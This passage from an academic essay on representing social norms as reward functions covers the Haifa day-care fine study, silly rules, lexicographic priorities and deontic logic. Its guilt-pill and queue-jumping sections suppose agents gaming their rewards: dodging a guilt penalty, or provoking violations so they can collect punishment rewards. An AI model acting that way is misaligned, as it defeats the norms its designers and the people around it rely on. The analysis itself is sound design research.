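Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.03, and a penalty of 10,000 lowers it to 0.003, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. If the penalty is 100 and the shop also takes the trinket back, stealing is worth 60(1 − p) − 100p and the threshold is about 0.19.

Very large penalties also deter honest customers, because the agent is penalized for being arrested, whether or not it stole anything. If the guard wrongly accuses one honest customer in twenty, an agent that faces a penalty of 1,000 expects to lose 50 by going into the shop, even if it plans to buy the trinket. It therefore stays outside and doesn't buy it.

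Now suppose that a machine learns from honest shoppers, while a guard at the door catches half of all thieves. Some shoppers may only fear the penalty of 100. Others may accept the norm against stealing, which can be written as a loss of 50 for the theft itself, whether or not anybody notices. (To keep the sums simple, assume that these shoppers don't mind the penalty.) The options are then worth the following:

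| | Buying | Stealing with the guard there (p = 0.5) | Stealing with the guard gone (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper who fears the penalty | 30 | 10 | 55 |
| Shopper who accepts the norm | 30 | 10 | 10 |

While the guard is there, a shopper who fears punishment and one who accepts the norm against stealing have identical payoffs. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning allow for human error by assuming that people choose worse actions less often, but that doesn't help tell the two apart, because stealing is equally bad for both. Even a thousand honest purchases are therefore no evidence of acceptance rather than fear. When the guard leaves, a robot that has learned the fear will steal the trinket, while one that has learned the acceptance will pay for it.

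Arnold and colleagues warn that a learner of this kind might know "what to do, but not why to do it". In many settings that would only make the robot bad at explaining its actions, but in the shop it also changes what the robot does.

Recordings from days without a guard would help somewhat. If a shopper still pays when p is 0.05, a fear of losing 100 can't explain it, but a fear of losing more than 600 could, and people differ in how much they dread a court appearance. A shopper who notices the robot's camera may also treat it as a guard.

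### When a fine becomes a price

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter defined a price as a payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden, a distinction that doesn't matter to Holmes's bad man. Ten dollars for an hour in the care home's car park is a price, whereas a ten-dollar fine for blocking the ambulance bay is a sanction. Paying the fine doesn't give a driver the right to block the bay again.

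Cooter argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. When a price goes up a little, people use a little less. A sanction imposes an abrupt penalty at the line between permitted and forbidden, so most people stay on the permitted side, and small changes in the penalty hardly affect them. A reward function can easily include such a jump. But if it deducts 10 for parking in the car park and 10 for parking in the ambulance bay, the numbers don't show which is forbidden.

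A field experiment reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) seems to show that people can also come to treat a sanction as a price. It followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, research assistants only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four were the control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

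The fine was low compared with a parking fine, which was 75 shekels at the time, or with a babysitter's pay of 15 to 20 shekels an hour. It also didn't grow with the delay, so a parent already ten minutes late could stay away another hour at no extra cost. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who had stayed behind.

The average number of late pick-ups per centre and week, worked out from the figures for each centre, was:

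| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness in the six centres rose for a few weeks, settled at about twice its earlier level, and didn't fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract didn't mention any consequence for lateness, so they could fear something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. In the model for this explanation, a severe owner can exclude children, while a mild owner can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which kind of owner they have, so at first they limit their lateness to avoid provoking her. When she introduces a fine, they conclude that she is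 mild. They still believe this after the fine ends, so they keep coming late.

If this explanation is correct, Holmes was right about these parents. They cared about the expected penalty all along, and the fine lowered their estimate of it without changing their reward function.

The other explanation is that the fine changed which norm applied. Before the fine, parents saw the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't take advantage of. The fine made this seem like a service they could buy as much as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini need a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

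They find some support in another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 IQ test questions for a flat payment of 60 shekels. Participants who could earn an extra 0.1 shekels per correct answer did worse than those who were told nothing about extra money. Neither group had an angry owner to worry about, so the result fits the idea that money changes how people see a request. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment tested rewards rather than fines.

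The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted on Econlib, doubted that Gneezy and Rustichini could have carried out the day-care experiment as they described it. After looking into it, he reported that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed to let him phone them about the study, and the data now covered each family separately. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often at the start also increased their lateness the most. This answers part of Rubinstein's criticism, but the same two researchers ran both studies and reported the second only in a short summary.

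Fines have reduced lateness elsewhere. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, *La construction d'une sanction*, 2014). Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa: the town had consulted parents beforehand; it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by the cost of lateness; and the fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort.

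Both explanations for Haifa fit this result. Parents had no reason to conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen, because exclusion was an explicit possibility, and they had less reason to think they were buying a service, because the town kept talking about the staff. Comparing one year with the next in a single town can't separate these effects. But the mayor clearly had a sanction in mind, because he expected an apology, which people don't normally give for paying a price. Overtime for late pick-ups had cost the town only about 9,000 euros in a year, and he complained instead about a parent who came an hour late after shopping at the supermarket and didn't even apologise.

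Survey evidence also counts against the Haifa result. When researchers described the day-care situation to people online, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. The surveys showed very little sign that fines displaced social motives. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behavior, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa effect as a general law. People probably start treating a fine as a price only when the fine is small and nobody has spelled out the obligation.

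### Guilt as a term in the reward

A defender of reward functions can reply to the shop example that the penalty doesn't have to depend on a guard. If the agent loses more than 30 through guilt whenever it steals the trinket, it will pay even in an empty shop. Guilt can also grow with the harm, since a fixed amount would not deter theft of expensive items. If guilt is k times the item's price c, stealing saves c compared with buying but adds a guilt penalty of kc. When k is above 1, an agent that could buy the item never gains by stealing it, whatever the price or the chance of detection.

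This is a complete answer to the original example in the behavioural sense. (It doesn't cover an agent that can't afford the item, which has to weigh the guilt against going without. The next section discusses the limits of such weighing.)

If the engineer penalises the feeling of guilt, the agent gains by avoiding that feeling. Suppose the agent can take a pill that prevents guilt but lowers its reward by 5. In an empty shop, it then does best to take the pill and steal a trinket worth 60, for a net reward of 60 − 5 = 55. Penalising the theft itself is safer because it makes the pill useless, but "guilt" is then only a name for a penalty on whatever the norm forbids, and somebody still has to supply the list of forbidden acts.

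The Haifa parents show why such a list can't be fixed in advance. Suppose a father values an extra half hour at 15 shekels, and the guilt of coming late is as bad for him as losing 20. He comes on time. If his guilt stays the same, a fine of 10 shekels raises the total penalty for lateness to 30, so he has even more reason to come on time. But if the fine replaces the guilt, the penalty is only 10 and he comes late. When the fine ends and the guilt doesn't return, he faces no penalty for lateness.

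A reward function with a constant guilt term therefore predicts that the fine reduces lateness. It can predict the observed rise if the guilt depends on whether parents see the teacher's time as a favour or a service. An engineer can add that as an input, much as Bicchieri's account makes people's wish to comply depend on what they believe others expect. The guilt term then works because it applies only where the norm does. If the information explanation is right, however, a change in guilt did not cause the rise.

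### Rebuking other people

Group members also use norms to judge each other, but a reward for the robot's own steps doesn't guide it in doing so. When a visitor pushes into the snack queue, the robot gets the same reward whether it objects, looks away or praises him.

These reactions are also the best evidence of whether someone accepts a norm or only fears punishment. A shopper who only fears the guard loses nothing when someone else steals a trinket, so a shopper who objects to the theft probably accepts the norm. A learner that records only what people do with their own shopping will not have this evidence.

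Reactions matter even more when a rule has no visible purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't. They stress that such rules aren't silly to the people who follow them. Their example comes from ethnographic studies of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him for it.

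Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a machine using inverse reinforcement learning might work out which steps make an arrow fly well, leave out the rest, and so break the Awá's rules. Whether this happens depends on the machine's reward function. If it has a term for smoked feathers, the machine could infer from the hours spent at the fire that people like smoked feathers, and then smoke them too. But it would represent the rule as a personal taste, which would not explain why the others mock the man with the bright feathers or predict whether they would treat the machine the same way.

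Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to study why a group would have rules like these. Members of the group meet in pairs, and each time an outsider has a chance to break a rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, she gets 0 either way. Members don't know how many others are punishers, so they estimate the number from the bystanders they have met. They can leave the group for good if it seems too low.

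Silly rules give members more chances to find out whether others still enforce the group's rules. They add interactions without reducing the number of important ones, so if 95 per cent of interactions involve silly rules, a member observes 20 bystanders for every important interaction. Similarly, a resident of the care home can't tell from a calm afternoon whether people still enforce the snack queue, but if someone stands with his back to the window and gets a sharp look, she knows that people are paying attention.

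Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers lose nothing by showing that they will punish, members lose less and less from their uncertainty as the share of silly rules approaches 100 per cent. In their simulations of groups of 100 agents, when members came to doubt the others without good reason, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members kept more of their members and were less likely to collapse. When the number of punishers really had fallen too low, those groups broke up faster, which also benefited their members.

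Groups can sustain many silly rules only if showing a willingness to punish reduces a punisher's payoff very little. When it reduced her payoff by 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. Over 20 interactions, a punisher could lose up to 0.4, and the one important interaction among them could gain her at most 1.

Some agents in this model are punishers by assumption, whereas those in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) learn to punish by trial and error. They move around a grid and get a reward of 4 for each berry they eat. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the agent's reward for every further berry drops to 1. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the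 drop.

Each agent can also fire a "punishing beam", which lowers its own reward by 20 and the reward of the agent it hits by 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one is marked by a colour change that only the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. In other groups, eating a harmless berry is taboo as well.

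The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents because punishment comes much sooner than the poison's effects. Adding the pointless taboo helped further. Agents learned to punish violations and to obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and the groups did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected something like this, because finding, chasing and hitting a marked agent is a difficult skill, and a second taboo gives agents more practice at it. Arbitrary norms are also useful in experiments. Wynn and colleagues tested language models on 48 of them because a model can't already know them from its training data and has to learn them from how a community reacts.

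These agents are bad men in Holmes's sense, because they comply only to avoid what the group punishes. Köster and colleagues write that they need not assume the agents understand rules or prefer to follow them. A hit takes away 35 points and a berry gives 4, so eating the harmless taboo berry stops being worthwhile once the chance of a hit exceeds about 11 per cent. The agents still enforce norms against each other, which counts in favour of representing norms as rewards. A reward for punishing can produce the enforcement that a reward over an agent's own steps leaves out. But these agents punish only for the 15 points, so a rebuke is not certain proof that the punisher accepts the norm.

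However, rewarding agents for punishing violations can give them a reason to provoke more. Punishing a violator earns nearly four times as much reward as eating a berry, so an agent that could tempt its neighbours into eating taboo berries would gain reward by doing so. Similarly, a care robot that earned a reward of 15 for each queue-jumper it rebuked would gain from more queue-jumping, and might start leaving the trolley unattended just before snack time. An engineer can fix this by also deducting 15 whenever anyone pushes in. A violation followed by a rebuke then adds up to zero, so the robot still has a reason to rebuke people but no longer gains by provoking them.

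Hart's objection about justification still applies after this repair. In the berry world, the environment decides which acts are wrong and marks the agents that commit them, and other agents earn reward by hitting marked agents. If a software fault marked an agent that had eaten nothing forbidden, the others would gain by punishing it and would have made no mistake according to their own rewards. In the care home, if someone scolds a visitor for pushing in and he explains that he was fetching sugar for a resident who felt faint, the person who scolded him owes him an apology. A reward that penalised unjust rebukes would handle this case, but to compute it, the robot would have to know what the visitor was allowed to do, and a reward for the robot's own queueing doesn't include that information.

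## Exceptions, conflicts and duties that arise after a violation

The visitor who pushed in to fetch sugar did nothing wrong, because the queue rule has an exception for emergencies. It has no exception for people who are merely busy. Suppose the care robot's reward function subtracts 10 for pushing in and adds 0.1 for each minute saved. Saving an hour adds only 6, so the robot waits. But if pushing in would save more than 100 minutes, the robot gets more reward by doing so, even without an emergency.

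People don't queue that long for a snack, but the time saved adds up across people. If the robot is fetching snacks for 25 residents and pushing in gets each of them a snack five minutes sooner, it saves 125 minutes in total and gives a reward of 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. Few people in the queue would consider getting those snacks five minutes sooner an emergency.

A penalty of 1,000 prevents this, but it also applies in every emergency the engineer forgot to list as an exception. If helping a choking resident is worth 500, the robot still waits its turn for the water. The penalty has to be larger than any sum of conveniences and smaller than the value of responding to any unlisted emergency, and there may be no such number.

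Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare an agent that weighs a norm with agents that treat it as a constraint. A simulated rescue vehicle should keep out of hazardous areas, such as burning or flooded ones. The weighing agent uses the formula

$$U = 100\,\text{rescued} + 50\,\text{carrying} - 100\,\text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

Picking up a victim adds 50 points, so the agent accepts up to 50 points in penalties for hazards and delay to do it. In the paper's example, a user sends the vehicle to rescue John. This agent drives through hazards, turns aside for another victim, Sheila, and reaches John too late. An agent that also obeys the hazard norm takes a safe route but still turns aside and fails to save John. A third agent saves John because it also accepts a detour only if it can still reach him in time.

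The illustration is a little unfair to weighing, because the formula scores the situation just after the vehicle picks up Sheila and can miss a later death. But looking further ahead would not be enough to protect John, because the formula values every victim equally and gives no weight to the promise to rescue him.

### Penalties without limit

An engineer who doesn't want a robot to break a norm for the sake of other rewards might make the penalty infinite. This works if the robot always knows what its actions will lead to. But it may overlook someone standing behind a pillar and step ahead of them by accident. If every errand carries some risk of this, every errand has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the robot can't use expected reward to choose a one-in-a-million risk of a violation over a certain one.

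Strict priority avoids the infinite sums. The robot compares the chance of a violation first and considers its task only if the chances are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, express this as an axiom called Safety First. Let o† be the outcome to avoid, and let p and q be any two prospects that cannot lead to it. Then for every ε above zero, however small,

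$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

This means that any chance of o†, combined with the best safe prospect there is, is worse than the worst safe prospect.

Under strict priority, if fetching a snack carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accidental violation and staying in the charging cupboard carries none, the robot stays in the cupboard every day. If every option carries some risk, it takes the safest, even if this reduces the risk by only a billionth and the snack arrives much later. The task affects its choice only when the safest options are exactly equally risky, which is common in small grid worlds but rare in a building full of people. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority is appropriate only for objectives that nobody may trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

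### When preferences are a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture all goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what this requires. They start from an agent's preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over histories, and state five axioms:

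- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
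- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1.

Preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The first four axioms, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, already guarantee a utility for whole histories. The fifth makes it a sum of Markov rewards. The convention of keeping to the same side in both halls breaks the fifth axiom, because keeping right in the second hall is better after keeping right in the first and worse after keeping left. No factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference.

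Strict priority breaks only continuity. Let A be a snack that arrives five minutes early without a violation, B a snack that arrives on time without one, and C a violation. With the original penalty, these are worth 0.5, 0 and −10. A lottery that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, is as good as B when

$$0.5p - 10(1-p) = 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p \approx 0.952$$

The robot therefore accepts a violation risk of up to 4.8 per cent to save five minutes. Under strict priority there is no such break-even point, because the lottery is better than B if p is exactly 1 and worse for any smaller p.

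In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, an agent still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, which means it considers the second number only when the first numbers are equal, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to decisions over time and show that two numbers are enough when one kind of outcome is infinitely bad. At least one rule that assigns a fixed action to each state is still optimal from every starting point.

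Norms can also put completeness in doubt. A resident wants her door closed at night, but the staff want to hear her if she falls. A manager may think neither privacy nor safety is better, without regarding them as equal. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a similar pair. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that can't be compared, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

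*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns that a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour may be inadequate unless that person's preferences satisfy these axioms. If a resident would never push in to save time, an algorithm that learns from her behaviour will still fit some finite penalty for pushing in. That penalty implies that she would push in to save enough minutes, although nothing she did suggested this.

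### What a single reward cannot rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several reward functions, such as one for the errand and one for each norm. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these functions only if some weighted sum of them does. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, and judging each policy by its worst score.

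They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, because they argue that learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy. If the reward only has to make one fixed policy optimal, a suitable Markov reward always exists.

In a single known building, a finite penalty can produce the same choices as strict priority. A finite environment has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. Let M be the largest difference in task reward between any two of these policies, and d the smallest difference above zero in their expected (discounted) violations. Any penalty above M/d is large enough. If M is 10 and d is 0.001, this threshold is 10,000. If the home opens a new corridor and d falls to 0.000001, the threshold rises to 10 million. So a reward can represent strict priority in the behavioural sense in one building, but the engineer has to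 recalculate the penalty for the next.

Their second result is about caution. Suppose a robot can either deliver five lunches for certain or take a route that gives it an even chance of delivering eleven or none. The risky route delivers 5.5 on average, but a care home would probably forbid gambling with people's lunches. Economists usually model such caution by applying a function to the total that makes each further unit count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this for all possible histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Any second reward that ranks every history in the same order as the first also ranks every gamble in the same order. An engineer can avoid this limit by recording in the state how many lunches the robot has delivered. If the first five are worth 1 each and the rest 0.5, eleven lunches are worth 8, and an even chance of them is worth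 4, less than the certain 5.

The third result concerns modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does. The paper's example is an instruction to remain always *able* to return to the starting point. Many norms in a care home are similar, such as the norm that staff must leave a resident able to reach her call button, whether or not she ever presses it. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for such a task, but no reward does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference. For example, a list of places where a parked trolley would block the way to the button becomes wrong when somebody moves the bed. An engineer could add the furniture's positions to the state, but would then also have to write the program that works out what the resident can reach.

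### Constraints and priorities instead of one number

Shakerinava and colleagues compare penalties with two methods that keep the norm and the task separate. Let R be the risk of a violation and C the cost of the task:

$$\min\, C + \lambda R \qquad\quad \min\, C \ \text{ subject to } R \le \delta \qquad\quad \operatorname{lex\,min}\,(R,\, C)$$

The first is a penalty, the second is a constraint and the third is strict priority. In their example, an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. The agent cuts through the region under the penalty and goes around it under strict priority. Under the constraint, its route depends on the limit δ.

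Constraints fit the way people often talk about norms, but a limit above zero can break independence. Suppose the robot may run a risk of at most 5 per cent of pushing in. Pushing in for certain exceeds the limit, so it ranks below waiting. But if there is only a 4 per cent chance that the robot will go to the trolley at all, a plan to push in if it gets there stays within the limit and saves time, so it ranks above waiting. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example that also breaks continuity. Under the 5 per cent limit, the best policy may be to push in at random on one afternoon in 20, and no resident would consider that following the rule. A limit of zero prevents this, but perhaps no policy can meet it in a crowded room.

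A designer can use strict priority without knowing in advance how much safety is possible. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn to follow it. One algorithm estimates each action's long-run value separately for each reward. In every state, it first discards any action whose value for the most important reward falls short of the best by more than a small tolerance τ. It then compares the remaining actions on the next reward.

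The method provably converges to the right policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions. These differences generally can't be known beforehand. If τ is larger, the eventual loss on the most important reward is at most τ/(1−γ), or 0.1 if τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The tolerance is useful in a care home because it lets the robot ignore a one-in-a-million risk and leave its cupboard. But somebody has to choose its size, which brings back some trade-off between the norm and the task. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the robot may break the norm while it is still learning.

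Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic about how well such methods work in practice. They describe the few earlier approaches as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursion that reinforcement learning normally uses to compute values, doesn't apply to them. Some could fail to reach the goal.

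### Reasons that a norm excludes

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that, besides ordinary reasons for or against an act, there are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his view, a mandatory norm gives someone a reason to do what it requires and also excludes some of the reasons against doing it. The excluded reasons shouldn't influence the decision at all, so Raz thought it was wrong to describe the norm as outweighing them.

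On this account, the queue rule excludes convenience, so it makes no difference whether pushing in would save five minutes or 5,000. It doesn't exclude illness, so if a resident feels faint, that immediately counts as a reason to push in. Enough convenience or enough illness would outweigh a finite penalty, but neither would outweigh an infinite one. Even a trivial rule can exclude all convenience and still yield to a fairly modest need.

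Suppose a care home tells a nurse to ignore her own convenience when she decides whom to help first. Two residents ring. Mrs Hall, at the far end of the corridor, has a need of 5, and Mr Price, next door, has a need of 4. Helping Mr Price first would also spare the nurse a walk, which is worth 2 to her. If she counted the walk, she would help Mr Price first (6 against 5), but if she ignores it as instructed, she helps Mrs Hall first (5 against 4).

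A defender of rewards can again let a weight depend on the role, ρ:

$$R = \text{need} + c(\rho)\,\text{ease}$$

Here c is 0 when she is on duty and 1 when she isn't. This reproduces her choices exactly, however many residents ring and however far she has to walk. The same method works for the queue, where a reward can give no credit for minutes saved by pushing in and full credit for helping someone who is ill. Some philosophers similarly think that exclusionary reasons are just ordinary reasons that outweigh others, or facts that change how much others weigh. This reply succeeds in the behavioural sense.

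This approach works less well when a machine has to learn c or use it for another purpose. A machine that watches the nurse on duty and finds that distance has no effect on her choices may conclude that she doesn't mind walking. If it also draws up the rota, it may then give her the longest corridor. Her tired feet are still a reason to give her a shorter one, since the instruction was only not to act on them when choosing between residents. The engineer also has to separate two effects of distance, because setting its weight to zero removes both. A long walk tires the nurse, which she should ignore, but it also keeps the resident waiting, which she shouldn't ignore.

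A reward for acts also doesn't account for why someone acts. Suppose Mr Price has the greater need, but the nurse goes to him only because he is nearer. She has done the right thing but disobeyed her instruction. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* treats the rightness of an act and the fittingness of a response as separate categories. In its example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes doesn't get things right, even though donating is good.

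### Exceptions as defaults

Excluding convenience still leaves the problem of listing the emergencies. Default logic, which handles conclusions that hold until something defeats them, lets a rule work without a complete list. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, apply it to norms. The queue rule would look like this:

$$\frac{\text{others are waiting} \;:\; \text{there is no emergency}}{\text{wait your turn}}$$

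The condition before the colon has to be proved, while the one after it only has to be consistent with what the reasoner knows. So if others are waiting and nothing proves an emergency, the robot concludes that it should wait. If it then learns that a resident has fainted, it withdraws that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic new information never removes a conclusion. Piazza and Sabatini take one example from Plato's *Republic*, where a person should return what he has borrowed, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. Another is the Jewish rule that men wear tefillin when they pray, except at night. In their system, this exception only requires adding "at night" to the facts that block the rule.

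A reward can include the same exception, as the snack robot's did when it waived the penalty in an emergency. The methods differ when the robot isn't sure. Suppose going ahead is worth 90 in a real emergency and costs 10 otherwise. If the probability of an emergency is p, the robot should go ahead when

$$90p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

A robot with only the default rule would wait for proof even if a crash and a shout from the next room made an emergency quite likely, so the reward is a better guide in this case.

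Conflicts between norms are harder for both default logic and reward functions. Suppose a nurse should answer every bell at once and never leave a frail resident alone in the bath, and a bell rings while she is bathing one. If each duty holds by default unless it conflicts with the other, default logic yields two consistent sets of conclusions, one for each duty, and doesn't rank them. Piazza and Sabatini defend letting a reasoner adopt either set, since a more sceptical approach can discard duties too early. The nurse still needs another rule that puts the bath first. The next section describes systems that plan with such rules. A reward function always ranks one violation as worse or both as equally bad, because it assigns each a penalty, even if nobody who chose the penalties thought about a bell ringing during a bath.

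### The white fence

Some duties apply only after someone has broken another duty. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In a familiar example, the rules for a holiday cottage say that there must be no fence, but that if there is one, it must be white. The duty to apologise after pushing into a queue is another example.

In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic, the usual logic of "ought" at the time, cannot handle such duties. His puzzle has four statements, which seem consistent and none of which seems to follow from the others:

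1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

Write O for "it ought to be that", g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". In standard deontic logic, Op means that p is true in every ideal world. The statements become

$$Og \qquad O(g \to t) \qquad \neg g \to O\neg t \qquad \neg g$$

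The first two statements imply Ot, because Jones goes in every ideal world, and in every ideal world where he goes, he tells them. The last two imply O¬t. There has to be at least one ideal world, and Jones can't both tell them and not tell them in that world, so the four statements can't all be true.

Moving the O to the front of the third statement, to give O(¬g → ¬t), removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty, because it now follows from the first. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any conditional that starts with his not going is true there. O(¬g → t) is therefore true as well. In this logic, obligations depend only on what happens in ideal worlds, and the world where Jones doesn't go isn't one of them.

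A ranking that includes imperfect worlds has no such difficulty. For the cottage, it can give 0 to no fence, −1 to a white fence and −2 to a fence of any other colour. The best outcome has no fence, and the best outcome with a fence has a white one. For Jones, the following numbers work:

| | He tells them | He doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| He goes | 0 | −1 |
| He doesn't go | −2 | −1 |

In the best cell, he goes and tells. If he goes, telling is better, and if he doesn't, keeping quiet is better. All four statements can be true together, and none is redundant. This counts in favour of utilities, and logicians have used the same idea. In 1969, Bengt Hansson analysed a conditional duty as what holds in the best of the worlds where the condition is true.

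However, the cottage rules fix only the order of the outcomes. The numbers 0, −1 and −5 would give the same duties but different choices under risk. Suppose the owner can either have a white fence for certain or let a contractor try to remove the fence, with an even chance that it is removed or that it stays and ends up green. With the original numbers (0, −1 and −2), both options are worth −1. With the new ones, the gamble is worth −2.5, so she should choose the white fence. The rules don't determine which set of numbers is right. And once the benefits of a fence are on the same scale, an owner who values her privacy at 3 will build one despite the rule against it, paint it white and accept the −1 in exchange for her privacy, like some of the parents who paid the day-care fine.

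### What the ranking leaves out

A nurse whose shift has ended may go home or sit with a dying resident. Both are permitted, although staying is better. If staying is worth 1 and leaving 0, an agent that maximises this value stays every night, as if it were a duty. If both are worth 0, the agent is indifferent, and the ranking doesn't show that staying is better. *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* explains the mismatch with a list of contrasts from the philosopher Selim Berker. Good and bad come in degrees, with a neutral point between them, but right and wrong don't. A ranking can represent the degrees, but to represent permission as well, a designer has to add a threshold and count everything above it as permitted. The agent is then no longer simply maximising one number.

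A ranking also doesn't distinguish explicit permission from the absence of a rule. Suppose no rule in the care home mentions robots in the lounge, so parking there carries no penalty. If the manager then says that the robot may park there, the penalty is still zero. But if the home later adopts a rule that all equipment must stay out of the lounge, the manager's permission gives the robot a claim to an exception that it would not otherwise have. Piazza and Sabatini's system has separate rules for obligations and permissions, so the permission stays on record.

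Justified breaches can also create new duties. Suppose the robot has promised to take Mrs Hall into the garden at three, and at three another resident falls. The robot is right to stay with him, but it still owes Mrs Hall an explanation and probably a walk at another time. If the engineer writes falls into the reward as an exception, the penalty for missing the walk disappears, and the robot has no reason to go back to her. Staff who go to the front of the snack queue owe nobody an explanation, because the rule never applied to them. The promise did apply, but helping the resident who fell was more urgent. A reward that is zero in both cases doesn't distinguish them. The engineer can fix this by recording the unkept promise in the state and deducting a little from the reward at every step until the robot has explained. This works only because the engineer already knew which breaches create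 further duties and what would fulfil them.

Adding a norm causes a different problem. Suppose the penalty for pushing into a queue is 10, and the home introduces a penalty of 6 for each sleeping resident the robot wakes. Two residents are asleep beside the end of the queue. Waiting there would wake both, for a total penalty of 12, so the robot pushes in. The two penalties together imply that waking two people is worse than pushing in, although nobody decided that. In a home with 20 norms, the weight of a twenty-first determines how it trades off against all the others at once, and Skalse and Abate's result means that a single reward that ranks policies by these norms can't avoid such weights. Strict priority needs only a place in the order for the new norm, but that place also settles every conflict in advance. With written rules, the manager can add "don't wake anyone" and leave its conflict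 with the queueing rule unresolved until someone notices it.

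## Norms written as logical rules

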